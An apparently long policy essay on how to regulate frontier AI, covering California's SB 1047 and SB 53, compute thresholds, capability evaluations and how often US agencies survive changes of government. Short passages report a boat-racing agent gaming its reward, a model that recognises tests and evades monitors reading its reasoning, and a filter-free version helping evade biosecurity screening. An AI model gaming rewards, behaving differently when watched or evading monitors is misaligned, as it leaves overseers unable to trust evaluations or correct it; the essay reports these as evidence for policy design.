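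In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson doubts that new technologies usually need new rules. Dickinson sees a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. The resulting laws tend to lock in early designs and favour established companies that can afford to comply. After Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, for instance, the small network Bluesky stopped operating there. Dickinson would rely on general law, the long-standing rules on negligence, contract, fraud and crime, which judges can extend case by case to new technologies.

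Part of this also counts against the institution-first strategy. Dickinson describes how agency rulemaking has become so slow and legally risky that agencies avoid it and turn to guidance and informal pressure. Delegated authority is supposed to keep rules up to date, but an agency that cannot finish a rulemaking will not update them.

General law has a serious gap in dealing with catastrophic risk, because a court ruling comes too late to undo an engineered pandemic. The threat of a lawsuit also deters developers less than it should, since none could pay for damage on that scale. Dickinson's examples of panic include novels, comic books and video games, which did not kill their users. Steamboats, however, killed people, and prosecution afterward was a weak safeguard. The surviving officers of the steamboat *Henry Clay* stood trial for manslaughter, and all were acquitted.

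Salib criticizes people who accept that catastrophic risk needs a law but oppose each one on offer. Vague terms, overstretched enforcers and heavier burdens on small firms are found in nearly every law, so objecting to them amounts to objecting to law in general. A critic who wants to wait should be able to describe a better bill and give some reason to expect it. Dickinson can do this more easily than most, because the law Dickinson prefers is already in force. Critics who were waiting for Congress have had less success. Salib predicted in June 2025 that no federal safety law would come soon, and by December 2026 there were strong bills but none had become law.

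### SB 1047 and its successor

California's SB 1047 is the main test of the rule-first strategy. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill covered models above both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that it also covered derivative models on which a third party had spent at least $10 million. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The final version replaced the Frontier Model Division of earlier drafts with a Board of Frontier Models.

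Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the industry lobbied hard against the bill because, without a federal law, it would have set a de facto national standard. OpenAI opposed it, as did the start-up investor Y Combinator, which wrote an open letter that more than 140 start-ups signed. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

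In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's size threshold. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Lindsey found that an earlier draft covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well as one above the compute line, and that lawmakers removed this clause after pressure from technology firms and trade groups. Industry pressure therefore widened a gap that Newsom then gave as a reason for the veto. His objection would still have partly applied with the clause in place, because it would not have caught a small model built for a single dangerous task.

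Newsom also wrote that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and promised to work with the legislature. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in their June 2025 report they favoured transparency and incident reporting. Wiener put much of that into SB 53, which had begun the year as a bill on whistleblowers and public computing. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

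| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million to train | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Safety plan | Submit to the attorney general | Large developers publish and follow their own |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Consequences | Liability for harm or imminent threats | Up to $1 million for breaking the law's duties |
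| New body overseeing models | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| Who can change the compute figure | A state agency, from 2027 | The legislature |

There is some evidence that the defeat helped. A co-sponsor quoted in the California State Senate press release on the veto said the bill had "inspired a national movement", but a co-sponsor has an interest in saying so. What followed is better evidence. The 10^26 figure survived even though the governor had attacked size thresholds, and Newsom publicly committed in his veto message to signing something. The fight also gave advocates practice, which Green-Lowe thinks they can get no other way.

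The policy writer Anton Leicht has argued that the veto did harm because a defeat in a state so friendly to regulation led politicians elsewhere to think the argument for AI safety law must be weak. But New York and Illinois later enacted frontier laws of their own, so the damage was probably not lasting. The clearer harm was to the substance of the law, since the provisions on liability, shutdown and the board did not return in California. The veto seems to have made a law more likely but also limited how strong it could be. Nobody can say whether a modest bill in 2024 would have passed a year sooner and left room for a stronger one.

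Lost fights also use up trust. Green-Lowe answers that waiting doesn't avoid opposition, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together had 299 federal lobbyists in 2024. Most worked on other subjects, but some would notice any serious bill. Green-Lowe is more worried about relying on one party, and thinks President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made later laws harder to pass while improving safety only slightly.

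### Treaties that would halt development

Some advocates want a rule that would stop certain AI development altogether. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of California's figure, and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of more than a handful of advanced AI chips would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor. ControlAI, a London campaign group, wants states to prohibit superintelligence for twenty years, along with steps toward it such as AI systems that improve other AI systems. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on prohibited uses and behaviours by the end of 2026. It gave examples, such as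 AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the wording to governments.

Vaguer texts are easier to sign. More than 200 of the 1,534 written submissions to a UN dialogue on AI governance called for red lines, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. Yet about ten organisations, most of them signatories of the Global Call, submitted a joint statement on unacceptable risks that did not name any, because they hoped to avoid putting officials off. CeSIA declined to sign it. Nobody can break a red line that does not say what it forbids, so a statement like this has none of the advantages claimed for rules.

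Any halt also has to account for China, where companies already build models near the frontier, as LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out. If only American developers paused, the danger could come from Chinese models instead. Supporters pursue a halt despite its low chance of success because they think the benefit would be enormous. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, once estimated that a strong international agreement with a slowdown would cut the risk of AI takeover from about 45% to 7%, and more recently put the lower figure at 19%. These are his personal judgements, but even with the revised figure, the agreement would more than halve the risk.

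### Rules that create their own enforcer

A treaty that limits compute would need someone to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. Supporters of specific rules answer that the same text can create both the rule and the body that enforces it. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have required developers who spend at least $1 billion on training to pass an independent audit before they could get a deployment permit. A new Frontier AI Administration would have reviewed the audits and could have demanded further safeguards. The group's plans also included an office to keep the technical thresholds current and a right for citizens to petition the agency and get an answer.

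The steamboat laws show what happens when the enforcer comes late. Lindsey thinks the detailed act of 1852 did make travel safer, but local officials still carried out the inspections. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with more than 2,400 people aboard, killing an estimated 1,700. It had been running illegally with a badly repaired boiler. In 1871, thirty-three years after the first steamboat law, Congress created a central Steamboat Inspection Service with power to write rules, inspect boats and license crews. Its duties later passed to the Coast Guard. The earlier rules had helped show why the service was needed.

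Putting the rules and their enforcer in one bill would avoid that delay if the enforcer survived the bargaining, but in California it didn't. An agency needs money and appointments every year, and opponents have reason to fear it. A number in a statute costs the state almost nothing, and SB 53 kept the number but not the board.

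## What happens to AI rules when capabilities change unexpectedly?

California has no board to revise the numerical threshold in SB 53. How much the state loses as a result depends on how quickly AI changes, because a fixed threshold works only while it tracks the danger, and it can stop doing so even if the law stays the same.

The Institute for Law & AI calls this failure "governance misspecification" in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, borrowing a term from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a system to play a boat-racing video game. They wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which were easier to measure. The system learned to circle and collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, and it never finished the course. Legislators take a similar risk when they want safety but write a rule about something easier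 to measure.

A rule is underinclusive if it allows conduct its makers wanted to stop, and overinclusive if it stops conduct they would have allowed. Every usable rule, including a speed limit, does some of both. The mismatch becomes serious when the technology changes after the rule is enacted and nobody updates it.

### A tape law and an orbital weapon

For years, record companies and makers of taping equipment argued over whether people could legally copy music at home. Congress settled the matter with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which allowed home copying and added a royalty to the price of digital recording equipment. The drafters expected digital audio tape to become standard in American homes, so they wrote detailed rules for "digital audio recording devices". A machine counted as one only if it could copy a "digital musical recording", and the Act excluded from that term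 any recording stored on an object that also held computer programs, so the law did not cover hard drives.

Digital tape never caught on. Music moved to computers instead, and the Rio, an early MP3 player, copied its files from a hard drive. The recording industry's trade association sued the Rio's manufacturer for ignoring the Audio Home Recording Act, but in 1999, less than seven years after Congress passed the Act, a federal appeals court ruled that it did not cover the Rio. The judges accepted that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since any manufacturer could now avoid it by passing music through a computer first, but they thought the plain wording allowed no other reading.

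In the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to "place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that travelled along an orbital path and came down on its target before completing a circuit. An object is not "in orbit" until it has gone around the Earth at least once, so this fractional orbital weapon did not break the treaty. It could also evade the American early-warning system, so the United States extended that system until it could detect and track the missiles. In 1979, the Soviet Union agreed to a ban that named fractional orbital missiles.

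The law failed because Congress had bet on the wrong technology, without anyone having to undermine it. The treaty failed because an adversary could build a weapon that fell just outside its wording. AI rules can fail in either way. The American response to the orbital weapon also bears on the choice between strategies, because engineers funded by the defence budget closed the gap well before negotiators did.

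### How to count compute

The most common proxy in AI law is training compute. An estimate takes four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that the training run achieves. Suppose a developer runs 20,000 chips for 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip is rated at 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. The run achieves 35% of that speed because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

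20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This model would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. With 37,000 chips, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26, just enough for SB 53 to apply. If those chips ran at 30% utilisation instead of 35%, the total would drop to about 8.7 × 10^25 and SB 53 would not apply. The developer knows these numbers or can predict them well enough to plan. Outsiders mostly have to guess because, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) notes, most of the well-known commercial developers do not publish their totals.

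The 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP thresholds date from 2023. President Biden's executive order that October introduced the higher one, along with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. Both of the order's thresholds would apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition. *Data-Centric AI Governance* calls 10^26 arbitrary, and nobody knew of a point at which models become dangerous, but the figures had a rationale relative to the models of the day. Outside estimates put GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold of 10^25 covered the existing frontier and one of 10^26 covered only future models.

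*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the drawbacks of setting a compute threshold above, at or below the frontier. Models above the frontier may have new abilities that are hard to predict, and a threshold set there means waiting for those models to appear. Models at the frontier may already be dangerous. A threshold below the frontier, such as 10^24 operations, is the most cautious, but it burdens developers who pose little risk.

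### How a capable model can stay below the line

Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. According to *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, cheaper chips explain a fourfold fall, which leaves a factor of about fifty for better methods and other savings. If methods for language models improve threefold each year, an ability that took 10^26 FLOP in 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 in 2026, well under both thresholds.

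Distillation is a second route, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model picks up much of the large one's skill for a fraction of the compute. A law could count the compute used to train the large model toward the small one's total, but a company that distils a rival's model through its public interface would not know how much compute the rival used.

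Developers can also improve a model's results by letting it work longer on each question, which uses compute after training has ended. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which solved over 25% of the problems in a hard mathematics benchmark where earlier models had solved 2%. The mathematician Terence Tao had predicted that those problems would resist AI for several years. A law that is based only on training compute does not account for such gains.

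Finally, anyone with access to a finished model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little further for a new purpose. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, note that people can do this without knowing how the original developer built the model, and without the developer knowing what they are doing with it. SB 1047 would have covered third parties who spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning, but not those who spent less. The EU ties its duties to models, and Winter and Bullock report that it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new model with its own duties or as a new version of the old one.

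### Too many models above it

Some capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold, while cheaper chips push more and more ordinary models above it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. These are 90% confidence ranges, and the database behind them probably biases the central estimates downward. If the EU's evaluation unit still had the 36 staff that Stan counted in July 2026, each would have about three to nine models above 10^25 FLOP to monitor.

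The European Commission has a legal duty to keep its compute threshold up to date. In February 2026 an internal note made reviewing the threshold one of the year's priorities for the AI Act and moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That order seems backwards for catching a dangerous model trained with little compute, because the Commission would need the criteria to cover a model below the threshold. By April, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, observers expected tens of models to cross the 10^25 threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

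Falling compute prices are a reason to raise a compute threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Political pressure is likely to favour raising it, because companies that a rule burdens without reason have lawyers and complain. For example, commentators soon noticed that Nevada's 2011 law on driverless cars, the first in the country, also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature replaced it with a better one. When an AI safety law misses a dangerous model, there may be nobody with a similar motive to point it out.

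### Did DeepSeek make SB 1047's cutoff obsolete?

SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock argue that this threshold made sense in the summer of 2024 but was more or less obsolete by January 2025, when the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 was state of the art, yet DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for its base model.

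The $6 million covers one successful training run. It excludes earlier experiments, failed runs, salaries and the further training that turned the base model into R1, so it doesn't show that a newcomer with $6 million could have built R1. These omissions are only a limited defense of SB 1047's $100 million threshold, because the bill also counted the cost of training a model and not the cost of running a laboratory. DeepSeek's uncounted training would have had to cost more than $94 million for the model to cross that threshold.

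The model would also have fallen below SB 1047's compute threshold. At an assumed price of $2 for an hour's use of one chip, $6 million buys 3 million chip-hours. With the same speed and utilisation as in the example above, the compute formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a twenty-sixth of the threshold. The dollar figure was therefore no worse a proxy than the FLOP figure in this case.

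Still, "obsolete" is too strong. The bill's sponsors aimed it at the largest models, and it would still have covered any company that spent $100 million on a run above 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek undermined the assumption that models below the cutoff would stay far behind those above it. A law that covers the first developer to reach a dangerous ability but misses a cheaper imitator some months later still gives officials time, which is useful if they do something with it.

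Winter and Bullock make a stronger case that the bill would have been hard to update. It applied only to models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a dollar threshold. From 2027 a state body could have lowered the compute threshold to 10^24, but DeepSeek's model would still have been exempt because of the dollar threshold, which only a new bill could change. Earlier drafts had no dollar threshold. Adding it made the bill easier to pass but harder to update, and Winter and Bullock think legislators probably did so to reassure start-ups that the law was for very large companies.

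### Testing the model instead

Instead of relying on compute, a law could require someone to measure what a model can do. This works fairly well for software that does one job. Wang and colleagues explain that evaluators of a hiring or credit-scoring system know what it is for, can limit the test to the inputs it will receive, and can reproduce each other's results. A general-purpose model has no single task, so evaluators test broad abilities with sets of questions that often look little like real use, and the resulting score is, like compute, a proxy for what the model can do.

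It is also a proxy that goes out of date quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and reached up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year and 32-fold in 18 months, a plausible gap between drafting a law and enforcing it. If a legislature names a particular test in a law, every new model will probably end up able to complete it.

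Someone therefore has to keep writing harder tests. METR has had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks to its collection, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also asked AI models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of them useful. For now the work depends on a small number of skilled people. A mandatory evaluation is a specific rule, but it needs a well-staffed institution to keep it meaningful after its first year.

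Some models can also tell when they are being tested. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of this than earlier models, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. If a model behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. A developer could carry out every evaluation the law requires, in good faith, and still release a model whose dangerous behaviour never appeared in testing.

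Evaluation can still find problems. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the biosecurity group received early access to Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. SecureBio found no clear jump in the model's biological abilities. But in a version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. A duty that covered only dangerous capabilities would have missed the problem, because the weakness was in the safeguards. The full product had refused these requests throughout, so the repair restored a second layer of protection. Both the testing and the repair depended on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation.

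METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of voluntary access more clearly. METR had unusual access to judge how much AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, but readers cannot check the reasoning. A public agency with a legal right to the evidence could at least check it for them. METR was also assessing work inside the company, which a test before release would examine late or not at all.

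### Four repairs and their costs

Drafters have several ways to keep a rule's trigger current as the technology changes, but each reduces certainty for developers or accountability to voters.

| Repair | What it helps with | Cost in certainty | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency may change the threshold | A number that has gone out of date | The line may move between planning a training run and finishing it | Unelected officials decide whom the law covers |
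| The trigger is the company's size or spending | Cheap, modified or slow-thinking models from large developers | Small, since companies know their own accounts | Small, if the legislature sets the figure |
| The trigger is measured capability | New methods that need little compute | Large, since a developer learns the answer only after testing | Influence passes to whoever designs the tests |
| Officials review the rule on fixed dates | Neglect | Small | Small, though the reviewers may be unable to act |

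American export controls on supercomputers show the limits of updating a number in a rule. In 1991 the government restricted exports of any machine that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. Officials raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999, and then three times in 2000, to 85,000 million. By the late 1990s, engineers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so a foreign buyer could build a restricted machine out of unrestricted ones, whatever the limit was. Officials had full power to change the limit and did so often, but they needed to change the measure itself, which the government kept until 2006.

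Regulators can also be slower than they hope. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that if companies redesigned chips to fit under the export limits for China, she would control the new chips "the very next day". Nvidia had already redesigned chips this way after the October 2022 limits, and the Commerce Department took a year to close the gap. It then waived the usual 30-day wait, so the new rule took effect in under a week. Shortcuts like this can be challenged in court, and skipping the usual comment period also removes the public's chance to object.

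Company-based triggers avoid most of the arithmetic. If a law covers every developer above a certain revenue or research budget, it doesn't matter whether a given model used 10^24 or 10^26 FLOP, or whether a fine-tuned model counts as a new one. SB 53 already uses revenue to decide which developers have heavier duties. But these triggers can miss a small developer with a cheap and powerful model, a possibility that DeepSeek brought to wide attention. They make sense if most of the danger will come from a few rich laboratories, but work poorly if it spreads beyond them.

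A trigger based on capability tracks the danger most closely. Developers' voluntary "if-then" commitments work this way. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that these commitments still depend partly on prediction and demand more of governments, which must be ready to respond when the condition is met. Unless officials published their tests, developers would also face the same uncertainty as in the classified federal testing of 2026, but published tests are easier to train for. Kolt and colleagues are less troubled by open-ended triggers because they expect rules that try to anticipate every case to fail in a complex system anyway.

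Scheduled review requires few resources, but its record is mixed. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat it as a formality, though it often works well in other countries. It also recommends that statutes state their purpose and tell courts to read every provision in light of it. Such a clause helps when a word is ambiguous, but it would probably not have helped with the Audio Home Recording Act, which explicitly excluded hard drives.

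Some critics would stop regulating AI models by their technical features. In *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, Frazier and Reddie (2025) argue that a small car driven by a teenager at 90 mph is more dangerous than a large pickup truck driven carefully through town at 10. They think the law should likewise focus on how people use AI and what data developers trained it on, though they concede that this may leave developers less sure of what the law requires. The approach suits errors in medicine or lending, but it suits catastrophic risks less well, because a terrorist will not disclose how they plan to use a model, and a system that escapes its developer's control may do so before anyone has deployed it.

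Frazier and Reddie would still accept compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* similarly treats it as a first filter to pick out models for evaluation. This seems the most defensible use of compute, because a threshold is predictable and easy to apply, and a developer whose model is flagged unnecessarily only has to do some extra testing. The filter can still miss models below the threshold that warrant scrutiny, so regulators also need a power, like the Commission's, to designate those models individually.

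None of these designs would work after a large enough surprise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to, including the spread of advanced chips, continued algorithmic progress and the public release of a catastrophically dangerous model. If thousands of groups could train such a model, no regulator could find them all, however well its threshold worked. Barnett adds that nobody may recognise the point of no return when it arrives, and recommends acting while the measures are still fairly cheap. This problem affects an agency that waits for clear evidence as much as a statute with an outdated threshold.

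Officials who can tighten a rule without a vote can usually weaken it the same way. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was easier to change than a statute, since agencies had wide discretion over the details and the president could rewrite the rest. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California law still uses the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which only the legislature can change.

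## How often do agencies, laws and treaties survive a change of government?

Political scientists have tested the belief, often drawn from cases like President Biden's order, that executive orders are fragile, statutes are durable and agencies are permanent. They followed hundreds of American agencies, laws and programmes over several decades. Their answers vary a great deal, partly because they disagree about what counts as an ending.

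### Counting the agencies that end

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) found that only about 15% of the agencies that existed inside the executive departments in 1923 had gone by 1973. But the method favoured survivors, because it compared only those two years and so missed every agency that the government created and closed between them.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, avoided this by using the government's official directory to list 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 of them (59%) had ended, although the article gives the figure as 62%. In a follow-up, *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) reports that 250 of 423 had ended, which is also 59%.

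Lewis counted an agency as ended if the government abolished it along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. A new name alone did not count, so the renaming of the US AI Safety Institute would not be an ending. In most cases the work continued elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, it created a board in the Transportation Department to take over the commission's remaining functions. The creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration counts as four endings because the new agency replaced four smaller narcotics agencies, even though the government was stepping up drug enforcement. The 59% is therefore a much better measure of how often governments reorganise than of how often they give up on a task.

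*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) followed 142 independent federal agencies, those outside the cabinet departments, from 1933 to 2011. Seventy-four of them ended.

These studies are easier to compare as yearly termination hazards. After ten years, 82% of agencies would still exist at a 2% hazard and 60% at a 5% hazard. Dividing the number of endings by the total years agencies spent in the sample gives an average hazard of 3.8% for Lewis (251 endings in 6,550 agency-years) and 1.5% for Boin and colleagues (74 in 4,885). Kaufman's figure comes from spreading a 15% loss evenly over fifty years.

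| Study | Agencies followed | Share that ended | Average yearly hazard | Left after ten years at that hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | In executive departments in 1923, checked in 1973 | 15% | 0.3% | 97% |
| Boin and colleagues | Independent agencies, 1933–2011 | 52% | 1.5% | 86% |
| Lewis | Created 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% | 68% |

Lewis's sample includes many units that presidents or department heads set up by order, which are easier to close. The independent agencies were mostly established by law, and twenty of them dated from before 1933, so they had already survived their early years. For a new AI body inside a department, Lewis's figure is probably the better guide. But Lewis left out advisory bodies and offices too small to appear in the directory, so a small testing centre with no powers might be less likely to survive than that figure suggests.

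An agency's risk of being closed also changes with age. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) studied 395 of the same agencies and found that the risk starts low, peaks about five years after creation and then falls, though the risk in the second year was not statistically different from the risk in the fifth. They argue that politicians wait to learn more about an agency before closing it, because agencies seldom make the news except when something goes wrong, and closing one is expensive and hard to undo. The pattern held after they allowed for opponents gaining power. It suggests that AI bodies founded in 2023 or 2024 are now in their riskiest years.

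Carpenter and Lewis also found that, contrary to what most people expect, agencies were less likely to be closed when the budget deficit was large. Closing an agency costs money at first, in severance pay, relocation and concessions to its supporters, and a government short of cash may not want to pay.

### When opponents take power

Lewis tested whether agencies were in more danger once the other party held the presidency or the House of Representatives. An agency's yearly hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when it was created. The hazard was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the presidency as under divided government, because an agency's defenders were less likely to control either branch. Carpenter and Lewis later estimated the increase under unified government at a little over 60%. Lewis calculated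 that the hazard rose by 236% when control of both branches switched from one party to the other.

These large multiples apply to a small yearly risk. If an agency normally faces a 2% chance of ending each year, its chance of ending within a four-year term is about 8%. Under a hostile president, those figures would rise to 3.3% and 13%. After a complete switch, they would rise to 6.7% and about 24%. Even in that case, the worst Lewis measured, roughly three agencies in four would still exist at the next election.

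Republicans won the 1994 elections after promising to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. In 1995 they eliminated the Bureau of Mines, along with its staff and most of its work. They ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency but moved most of its people into the US Geological Survey. The Geological Survey, which had existed since 1879, was the third target and survived.

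Lewis's data record only whether an organisation existed, so they are a much better measure of formal survival than of whether it could still do its work. Opponents who find an agency too difficult to abolish have reason to cut its money and staff instead, so the termination figures probably understate the effect of a hostile government.

### Insulation after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Congress has several ways to protect an agency from presidents, and Lewis's 2004 paper compared how well they worked. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to be terminated in a given year as those created by executive action. Agencies exempt from the normal White House review of their budgets had about a 60% chance of lasting fifty years, compared with about 20% for others. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had a 35% chance, compared with 25% for others. Agencies that had to balance their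 appointees between the parties were more than twice as likely to last fifty years as others. These fifty-year figures come from a statistical model, because hardly any agency in the sample was old enough to have reached fifty.

Part of the difference may come from the support an agency already had. Congress is more likely to pass a law for an agency it values, and that support would help the agency survive even without the law. Lewis controlled for the agency's size and type and for whether government was divided when it began, but no one can measure support directly. Still, CAISI has no statute of its own, and giving it one is the easiest way for its supporters to protect it from a change of government.

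On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court took one of these protections away in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission. The law allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Court ruled 6–3 for the president. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* explains that the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect commissioners in this way, and held such protections unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Ballotpedia describes earlier rulings, in 2020 and 2021, that struck down similar protections for the heads of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency.

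On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court declined to let the president remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor* (2026) presents this as a sign that the central bank has a special constitutional status. National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* describes a narrower ruling, that the administration had not given Cook a chance to answer the charges. Either way, an AI regulator can't expect the same treatment, because a body that investigates companies and fines them would look much more like the agencies that lost their protection from removal. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts gave the courts and the Federal Reserve as examples of offices that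 might lack executive power, but not agencies such as the one that polices discrimination at work.

The loss matters less for formal survival than it first appears. Fixed terms had the weakest effect of any protection Lewis tested, and the effect was barely significant even by a lenient statistical test. Lewis also cites research showing that presidents gained control of the National Labor Relations Board through ordinary appointments in about two years on average, despite its members' fixed terms. Creation by statute and control over the budget made more difference, and the ruling on dismissals leaves both in place.

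The ruling could still do harm more slowly. Lewis thinks insulated agencies last because their policies stay close to the middle of Congress, which changes less from one election to the next than the presidency does. A president who can replace every commissioner can pull an agency well away from that middle, which gives the next government a reason to close it. Lewis assumed this mechanism rather than testing it, and it is too early to measure the ruling's effect.

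An earlier decision, *Loper Bright* (2024), affects what agencies can do while they exist. For forty years, under a precedent called *Chevron*, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Judges now decide for themselves which reading is best, so an agency that stretches an old statute to cover AI is more likely to lose in court than it would have been in 2023. But if Congress plainly gives an agency a decision, such as where to set a compute threshold, the agency can still make it. The change also limits hostile administrations, which can no longer count on judges to accept a weaker reading of an old law. On balance, *Loper Bright* makes it more valuable for advocates to get precise delegations into the text of a bill.

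The termination rates all predate these rulings. They are still the best available guide to how often governments abolish agencies, because abolishing one requires the same votes as before. They are less useful for predicting how independently a surviving federal agency will behave.

### The risk of adapting early

The case for institutions depends on their ability to adapt when AI changes. Boin and colleagues studied whether adaptation helps agencies survive. They took a change in an agency's official mission statement as a sign of adaptation and compared its timing with that of new legislation about the agency.

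Changing the mission had no reliable effect in general, but timing mattered. Agencies that changed their missions the year before a new law faced more than seven times the usual hazard, and those that changed two years before faced about four times. Agencies that changed two years after a law faced about an eighth of the usual hazard. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for clear orders. They suggest that an unprompted change attracts political attention and raises suspicion that something is wrong.

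The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, seems to have closed because control of Congress changed. Congress created it in 1972, and Carpenter and Lewis describe how it expanded into areas outside its original charter, such as health care. Democratic majorities overlooked the expansion, but many Republicans resented it. After Republicans won Congress, they closed the office in 1995, officially to save money. Its exemption from White House budget review did not protect it.

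This counts against the institution-first strategy, because an AI agency that waits for Congress to notice each new capability will usually be late. But the evidence is weaker than a sevenfold risk suggests, because early changes occurred in only about 1% of the agency-years, or roughly fifty cases. Agencies already in trouble could also have rewritten their missions to save themselves, with Congress then acting on the trouble rather than on the rewriting. Mission statements are also a crude measure of adaptation, since a testing centre that replaced all its tests but kept its stated purpose would not count as having adapted.

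A legislature can reduce the danger by requiring an agency in advance to revise its tests and thresholds as the technology changes, so that the agency is following instructions when it does so. The same study found two other risks that matter for the design of an AI body. Agencies with the smallest budgets faced about three times the hazard of larger ones, and agencies with sunset clauses faced about two and a half times the hazard of those without.

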